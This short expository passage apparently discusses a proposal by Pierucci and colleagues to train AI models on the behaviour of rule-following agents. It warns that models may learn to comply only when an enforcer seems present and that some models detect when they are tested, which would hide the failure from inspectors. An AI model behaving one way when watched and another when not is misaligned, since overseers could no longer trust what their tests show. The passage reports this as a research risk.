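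Pierucci and colleagues suggest recording how agents behave under well-enforced rules and training new models to imitate the agents that complied. The new models might then keep following the rules out of habit, even when nobody was watching. But they might instead learn to comply only when they saw signs of an enforcer, especially if the training examples always included such signs. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so an inspector would find it hard to know which lesson the new models had learned.
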